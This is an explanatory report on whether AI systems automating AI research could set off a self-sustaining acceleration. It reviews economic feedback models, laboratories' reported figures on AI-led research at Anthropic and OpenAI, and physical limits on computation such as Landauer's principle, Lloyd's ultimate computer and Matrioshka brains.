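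Trammell therefore adds another input to the equation, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes everything that helps researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. The scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or this technology, limits how much useful research gets done. If a laboratory can run 20 million AI researchers but coordinate only a million, the other 19 million add nothing.

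Whether automated research accelerates then depends partly on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result after full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as growth in research inputs | The usual forecast holds |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technology being researched | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
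| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

We can't tell which of these cases is right from the historical estimates of r. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so we can learn little from past data about what happens when researchers are abundant. Chan and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They note that researchers have checked the standard models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that problems that must be solved in sequence and the limited speed of hardware rule out infinite progress in a finite time.

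AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

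No one has measured where the limit lies. Trammell proposes having increasingly large groups of AI agents work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed period. If a thousand agents achieved little more than a hundred did, researchers could test how far better coordination tools raised the limit. The fixed period matters because, in a longer trial, the easiest improvements would run out, making extra agents look less useful than they are.

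### Shorter loops

Laboratories can avoid some of these delays by improving an existing model, for example with better scaffolding or more post-training (training after the main run). Forethought thinks large enough gains of this kind could allow a very fast take-off without training any model from scratch. Chan and colleagues also suggest improving the same model repeatedly, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

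Ord doubts that the shortest loops can sustain an explosion alone. An AI system might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects the improvements would run out quickly if the model inside stayed the same. Designing better methods for the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips can take decades. A laboratory could make rapid progress between major training runs but then have to wait for the next one to go further.

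The relevant generation time may therefore change during an acceleration. It could be days while post-training still brings large gains, then months once only a new base model would help. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for post-training that uses automatically checked tasks. These reports would show whether generation times were getting shorter, but not how short they could become.

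### Why Ord doubts an explosion

In July 2026, Ord said that AI self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, partly because writing code may not be the main constraint on AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments matter, notice important conceptual problems and invent new kinds of model, and he thought AI systems had not yet shown they could do this. Even if AI systems learned to do everything human researchers do, progress might level off as the systems became more complex or approached basic limits.

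He still considers an explosion in AI capabilities credible. Much depends on whether AI research mainly requires trying many small adjustments and keeping those that work, or occasionally finding a different kind of idea. If small adjustments are enough, he thinks an explosion could happen, and he could not rule out this happening within nine months.

Ord argues that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would not make growth singular, could be dangerous. AI might speed up work on new capabilities more than work on safety, and larger jumps between models would give society fewer chances to learn from the failures of weaker systems. A laboratory six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equivalent to five years of progress at the earlier pace.

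## How strong the feedback is in 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to measure whether AI helps AI research enough for an acceleration to sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation that it probably does not yet. In October, Tadepalli asked whether recent trends would eventually be enough, and found the evidence almost evenly balanced.

### A threshold of 15% per point

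Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency

(Growth rates here are natural logarithms, on which one unit is a 2.7-fold increase.)

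The return to research is the ratio r, counting compute as part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing power at the leading laboratories have also roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

The last number comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in compute.

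The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become about 15% more productive when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. The gain per point is then

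4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%

This is well below 15%. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over 16 points to reach the threshold. The comparison is loose, partly because the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9% per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. If that product stayed constant while staff and chips kept growing steadily, algorithms would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without AI's help. Progress would slow again if staff and chips stopped growing.

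### Why fourfold is probably too high

The fourfold figure is the staff's own assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers, who were likewise assessing themselves, reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. An earlier METR study measured experienced programmers' work in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down.

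Research effort also includes compute, so it grows by less than people's productivity does. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight, making people four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per ECI point would then fall from 9% to 3%.

Anthropic does not claim that AI has doubled its pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood finds that hard to believe if "uplift" means how many times faster staff effectively work. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up of human work would be enough to double overall progress, and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. On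 Redwood's view, a fourfold productivity gain would already bring Anthropic close to doubling its pace, which is one reason to doubt that the gain is real.

### How the result could change

The feedback may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points can hide such a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

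The return to research is also uncertain. Ho guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, the return rises from 1 to about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The table shows the results for both rates and for different estimates of the productivity gain over 16 points. Values above 1 mean acceleration sustains itself.

| Productivity gain | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop if efficiency triples yearly | Strength if efficiency rises tenfold yearly |
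|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. But the table treats the whole gain in people's productivity as a gain in research effort, so even that result is probably too high.

The return may also be lower than calculated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure because they do not know how much laboratories spend on each input, and because the estimate of efficiency growth also predates the rise in agent use.

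Chan and colleagues likewise believe that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, though they think the newest systems are probably approaching it.

### Two conditions that must both hold

In the usual research equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates gains in capability from gains in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, so doing the same task better counts as higher efficiency.

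If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still do the rest and eventually limit the pace. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but a fixed amount of compute has to cover all of them. The supply of AI labour doesn't grow, so it can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines long-run progress.

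Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, this is again r:

0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

These rates correspond to efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.4-fold.

Capability is harder to measure, because no one has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli estimates its growth from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He infers from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

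Only part of this growth would continue on a fixed stock of chips, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. He then has to allow for how far work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others, and uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The return for capability is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Here 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, and 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon. A return of 3.45 means that each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit set by human-only tasks about elevenfold. With the slower trend since 2019, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days, the return would be about 2.3, still well above 1.

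Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on the published evidence:

| Return | Baseline estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is below the baseline mostly because two baseline values, 1.31 and 0.61, are towards the favourable end of their ranges.

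Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In 37%, AI became capable enough but efficiency improved too slowly. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but AI did not become capable enough, and in the remaining 7% neither condition held. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

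He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress produced one.

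The model includes only the compute that laboratories use to run AI researchers, and leaves out compute for experiments and training. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold. The model also leaves out some reasons progress could be faster. It assumes that AI never automates all research, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient.

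The capability estimate also depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. Some research tasks, even short ones, may be hard to automate because their results are hard to check. If such tasks are common, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than one would predict from the time horizon.

Tadepalli's result is consistent with the estimate that feedback is now below the threshold. His conditions describe what happens in the long run if efficiency and capability keep improving at recent rates. AI could be doing too little research today to sustain an acceleration, and the feedback could still pass the threshold later.

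### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own measures of how much research AI does. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

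The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the estimate. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

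Anthropic's model is therefore grading its own contribution, which could make the 26% too high. The index also weights tasks by how much staff time they take, according to Tadepalli. If people spend less time on a task as AI takes it over, the task counts for less, which could make the 26% too low.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research mainly by surveying 16 staff members, because the model had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests.

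OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly measures how much the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer hours in total than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

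An agent can spend hours on work that fails or that no one needs, so its working day is not equivalent to a person's. OpenAI says agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rates exclude tasks with unclear outcomes. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

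OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects the speedup in overall progress to be smaller than the increase in these figures.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at research decisions, which Ord doubted it could make. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had done better half the time, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This is another case of a company measuring its own product, and choosing well at one step of a project takes different judgement from choosing the project.

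### Why more code need not mean faster progress

At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Engineers there merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure matches the productivity gains that people report, even at Anthropic.

One explanation is that people ask AI for code they would never have spent time writing themselves. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the extra code would have very little value.

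Another is that other work takes up more of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes

0.60 + 0.40/8 = 0.65

of its original time, so it finishes about 1.5 times as fast. If reviewers also have to read eight times as much code, the gain could disappear.

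The same can happen within the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model trained by two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one process ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises only 1.8-fold, and improving that process further can never raise the total gain above twofold. AI may be especially good at improving parts that take little compute to test, such as the code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that end when the remaining parts limit further gains.

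If acceleration stays limited to skills whose results AI can check itself, such as programming, better research benchmarks will be little help in estimating the effect on the economy.

### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were already making research much faster, capability should eventually rise faster too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. The ECI started rising faster in early 2024, but coding agents were not yet in wide use, so they cannot explain that change.

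Mythos Preview looked like a new jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's own ECI scores for the model and gives reasons for caution. Mythos Preview may have been larger than earlier Claude models, in which case the jump could come from more compute and progress could slow again. Anthropic may also have optimised more for the benchmarks it uses internally.

The technology writer Ramez Naam adjusted Anthropic's score to match public ones and found a less impressive gain. His reading fits the view that AI progress has not kept speeding up. It is weak evidence, though, because his figure for Claude 3 Opus, an older model, does not match the published score, and the AI system he used for the adjustment may have made errors.

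A single model is a poor test of how strong the feedback is, because benchmark scores can jump when a company trains a larger model, and a faster pace of research may take months to show up in a finished model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

### The figures that would decide it

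The most useful missing figure may be how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers, compared with salaries and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies divide their spending efficiently, the gain in research effort per ECI point is

γ × share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers

Here γ measures how much extra AI labour one ECI point is worth. Older data suggest γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so making the AI researchers one ECI point better has about the same effect as running 15–30% more of them.

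The gain has to exceed 0.15. Even with γ at 0.3, laboratories would have to spend more than half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to exceed that, and with γ at 0.15, no share would be enough. If algorithmic efficiency really improves tenfold a year, the required share falls to between a quarter and a half.

No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day for the median researcher comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. However, this is based on the price customers pay rather than OpenAI's own cost, and there are no matching figures for salaries and experiments. The share of compute that OpenAI's coding agents use has grown 100-fold, but this growth is hard to interpret without the starting share.

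Tadepalli's model needs different data, above all on how quickly the inference compute needed for a fixed standard of work has fallen in frontier models, because his main estimate comes from a small number of openly available ones. Anthropic could also regularly publish its ratings for all 378 categories of work, so that outsiders could see how quickly the human-only share is shrinking instead of inferring it from time horizons.

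Companies now choose which of these figures to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on research spending, algorithmic efficiency and the share of research contributions made by AI.

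Laboratories could also measure the gain per ECI point directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A laboratory could give some teams its latest model and others an older one, with equal compute for experiments. A 15% difference between models one point apart would be hard to detect in a small trial. If the models were five points apart, reaching the threshold would require research to go about 2.2 times as fast with the newer model, which would be much easier to detect.

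## How far physics lets computing go: computronium as a thought experiment

Even if AI research came to sustain its own acceleration, physics would still limit the computers it runs on. Computronium is a hypothetical material that helps to show where those limits would stop the growth of hardware. Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came up with it in 1991 as programmable matter, a substance that could model almost any real object. The word later came to mean the best computer theoretically possible per unit of matter, as the AI theorist Marcus Hutter defines it in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). No one knows how to make computronium, but the thought experiment assumes perfect engineering to see which limits remain.

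Hutter notes that computing can grow inward or outward. Inward growth turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers, and has to stop at computronium. Outward growth turns more matter into computers, and has to stop when no more is within reach. Today computing grows in both ways, through better chips and more of them.

### How much better silicon chips could get

Nearly all AI chips use CMOS, the standard technology for digital silicon. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. CMOS chips spend most of their energy switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so one operation takes roughly

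E = n · Q + n · C · L · V²

Here n is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the heat from each switch, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it takes per volt), L is the length of wire that each switch charges, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed that a very simple operation, on 4-bit numbers, would need between 30 and 3,000 switches. For the other quantities they compared today's chips with what future ones might reach:

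| Quantity | Today, roughly | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 10^−16 to 10^−13 joules | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^−10 farads | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads |
| Wire per switch | 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

If every limit falls in the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation, so perfecting only one of them would save at most half the energy. Wires may be harder to improve, since their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

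Ho and colleagues ran a simulation over all these ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The circuitry required grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length, so the limit for 16-bit operations is about 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, performed 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so efficiency could improve 207-fold before reaching the limit. One standard deviation in the simulation is a factor of five, so the possible improvement could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold.

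If efficiency keeps improving by about 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI hardware, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take 16 years and bring CMOS to its limit in the late 2030s. A 40-fold gain would take 11 years, and a 1,000-fold gain would take 21 years.

The estimate understates the energy that memory uses, because it mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching one bit from external memory now takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Memory can also limit speed. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), which sets out a chip design for robots, explains that faster arithmetic doesn't help a processor that is waiting for data. On the other hand, the limit applies only to conventional chips. It doesn't cover chips that compute with light or analogue signals, chips that calculate inside their memory, or reversible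 designs, which avoid some of the heat.

Computing could keep getting cheaper after its energy efficiency stopped improving. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost only about $3,000, so cheaper manufacturing alone could bring large savings. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines the same efficiency limit with very cheap electricity and allows computing power per dollar to rise 100,000-fold, though it warns that other bottlenecks may come first. Once efficiency stopped improving, however, every doubling of computing power would need twice as much electricity, whatever the chips cost.

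### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

A lower limit on energy use applies to any computer that erases information, whatever its materials. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases heat of at least kT · ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

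*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains why discarding information produces heat. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, but computers routinely merge logical states. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0 alone. Because the physical states can't merge, the difference between those inputs must persist elsewhere, usually as random motion of molecules, which is heat.

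Some critics reply that a computer's starting state already determines all its data, so erasing a bit loses nothing. Bennett answers that a device that can merge two computational paths wastes the energy even if the computation only ever takes one of them. He accepts that Landauer's principle is largely a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, so a computer could break the principle only by breaking that law.

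At Landauer's minimum, one joule can erase 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the efficiency of 2026 hardware at about 10^12 operations per joule. Dividing the first number by the second would exaggerate the headroom, because each arithmetic operation erases many bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) account for this in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 bits, which they raise to 10 to cover intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 3 million times the 10^13 they assume for current chips.

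A machine that erases bits would probably fall well short of that. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and even their simplest 4-bit operation switches 30 transistors. Together, these two factors could remove two or three of the six and a half orders of magnitude.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a much larger gap, estimating that current AI hardware is 10^19 to 10^20 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. This figure is easy to misread, because most of the gap comes from the trillion or so operations a model performs to generate one token. Closing the gap would require producing the same token with almost no calculation, which no one has shown to be possible.

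The human brain is better evidence that hardware can improve a lot. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as the digital hardware that runs AI today.

### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid Landauer's minimum energy loss by not erasing anything. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, so that the computer could always work out its previous state from its current one. It keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then reverses its steps to return the rest of its memory to its original state.

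Reversible computers save energy by running slowly. In one kind that Bennett describes, the energy lost per step approaches zero as the speed does. If the two fall in proportion, a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed uses a tenth of the energy per operation and a hundredth of the power. A laboratory could then run a hundred such chips on the power of one chip at normal speed and do ten times as much work, though each calculation would take ten times as long. This would suit a laboratory that wanted to run more AI researchers in parallel, but it would lengthen any training run whose steps have to happen in order.

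Reversible circuits could save energy long before ordinary chips approach Landauer's minimum. *RENESIS* (2026) puts the energy of a CMOS switch at about a million times that minimum. An ordinary circuit loses nearly all of this energy as heat, but a reversible one can recover part of it. The paper presents a tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and is designed to minimise energy use at every stage.

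In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) points out that reversible CMOS circuits still move thousands of kT of energy at each point in the logic. He proposes using the spins of particles in a semiconductor instead. With the losses he assumes for an existing device, each operation would use about a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy at 4 K, and a better device might use less than the minimum. Cooling would cancel some of the saving, since even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 K needs 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 K.

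No real computer could reduce its heat to zero. It would make errors, and correcting them means erasing the wrong bits.

### A speed limit and a one-kilogram computer

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can work. A step of a computation has to leave the system in a state that is fully distinguishable from the one before. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, showed that this takes a time of at least

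t = πħ/2E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The highest possible rate is 2E/πħ, or about 6 × 10^33 steps a second for each joule. These are joules that the computer contains, not joules it uses up, so the figure is not comparable with the efficiency limits for chips. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that some quantum states reach the limit exactly.

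In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components would not raise the total, because each component would work more slowly. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, but critics objected that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

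Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine. To use all its energy and memory, its matter would have to become a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. No one knows how to control such a plasma precisely enough to compute with it. The machine would also have to remove its errors as heat. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through its surface, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

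Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would shorten the distances signals have to travel, but would not raise the number of operations per second. The black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, and no one knows whether an answer could be read out.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores about one bit in each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations a second. Heat would stop it long before it reached that speed. If one operation in a billion erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would have to shed

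10^31 × 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 2.9 × 10^10 watts

or 29 gigawatts (GW), about half of what all the world's data centres use. Reading its memory is a problem too. At a trillion bits a second, a computer with only 10^23 bits would need thousands of years to read them all once. For any computer that people might build, then, energy and heat are much tighter limits than the quantum limit on speed.

### How much sunlight there is

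Outward growth depends on how much energy computers can collect. Data centres used an average of about 55 GW in 2025. The table shows how long their demand could grow before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth, and then the Sun's whole output. The International Energy Agency's projection for 2030 implies the slower growth rate, 14% a year.

| Supply | Power | Multiple of data-centre use in 2025 | Years, doubling every year | Years, growing 14% a year |
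|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 watts | about 3 million | 22 | about 115 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | about 7 × 10^15 | 53 | about 280 |

Collecting all the sunlight that reaches Earth would leave none for crops or forests, so the practical limit on Earth is lower. But a lower limit changes the dates little. If only a tenth of the sunlight were available, annual doubling would reach the limit about three years earlier.

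Davidson and colleagues get similar dates by a different method. They start from an estimate that AI chips alone were using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, so AI's energy use could grow about 300,000-fold. Collecting sunlight in space could multiply it by a further billion. If AI's energy use doubled every year, it would reach the limit on Earth after about 18 years and the limit in space after about 48.

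Doubling every year would require something like the automated economy Binder describes, in which machines build power plants and factories without waiting for human workers. That pace could not continue beyond the Solar System. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but Ord notes that growth between them would be slow and cubic. A civilisation spreading in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the elapsed time, so each doubling takes 26% as long as the expansion has already lasted. After 10,000 years, the next doubling would take 2,600 years.

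### The Matrioshka brain

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Robert Bradbury described a computer that would use a star's entire energy output. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls, because it would consist of several shells nested around the star. The innermost shell would collect the starlight, compute at a high temperature and give off waste heat. The next shell would use that heat to compute at a lower temperature, and so on outwards.

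Heat and signal delay would limit such a machine. Its outermost shell would have to radiate the star's entire output into space. Erasing bits costs less energy at lower temperatures, but a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A cooler shell therefore has to be much larger, and signals take longer to cross it. For the Sun, the standard formula for heat radiation gives:

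| Temperature of the outer shell | Minimum energy to erase a bit | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 1.0 × 10^−21 joules | 15 | 4 hours |
| 30 K | 2.9 × 10^−22 joules | 170 | 2 days |

Distant parts of the machine could work on separate problems but could not closely coordinate on one. Bradbury's idea grew out of discussions of "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet. These would have less power but much shorter delays, since light takes about half a second to cross Jupiter.

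A Matrioshka brain that spent the Sun's whole output erasing bits at 300 K could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would perform about 4,000 times as many operations a second, which illustrates how unrealistic his limit is as a target for engineers.

### Adding up the headroom

Davidson and colleagues combine their limits on hardware with an estimate of how far software could improve. They measure everything in effective compute, so they can multiply the factors.

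| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^13 |
| Better chips of the current kind | about 10^2 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 10^6 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | about 10^5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | about 10^14 |

Software, chips near Landauer's limit and energy collected on Earth could together increase effective compute 10^24-fold. Using all the Sun's energy would raise that to 10^33-fold. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate AI would reach the first limit in 24 years and the second in 33. Hardware alone could grow 10^11-fold on Earth, which would take about 28 years at the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales.

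Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough research note. Software makes the largest contribution on Earth, but their estimate of it is among the least certain. Like Davidson and Houlden, they base this estimate on a comparison of AI training with human learning, and their result is in the upper half of Davidson and Houlden's range. They also assume that people would not stop the growth and that the materials for the chips and solar panels would be available.

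These doubts hardly affect the main conclusion because the totals are so large. If AI achieved only half of the 24 orders of magnitude of growth available on Earth, effective compute would still grow a trillionfold. Physics therefore rules out endless exponential growth but gives little reason to expect a plateau soon. A plateau well before the physical limits would need another cause, such as the cost of factories or the difficulty of finding better algorithms.

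Physical limits cap what computers could do, but they don't show that people or AI could build machines near those limits. Chipmakers have improved CMOS through decades of small steps, and profits from each generation helped pay for the next. A reversible computer made from particle spins might need years of investment before it could compete with ordinary chips.

### More computation and more intelligence

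A trillionfold increase in computation would not necessarily make AI a trillion times more intelligent, and it is unclear what that would even mean. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran a thousand times faster, its members would make the same decisions as before, only sooner. If only the members sped up, they could think longer about each observation, but they would have no more information. Hutter suspects that extra thought can get only so much out of limited information.

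This matters less for AI research than for many other fields, because most AI experiments are computations, so they would also run faster on better hardware. A clinical trial would still take as long as the patients' bodies took to respond.

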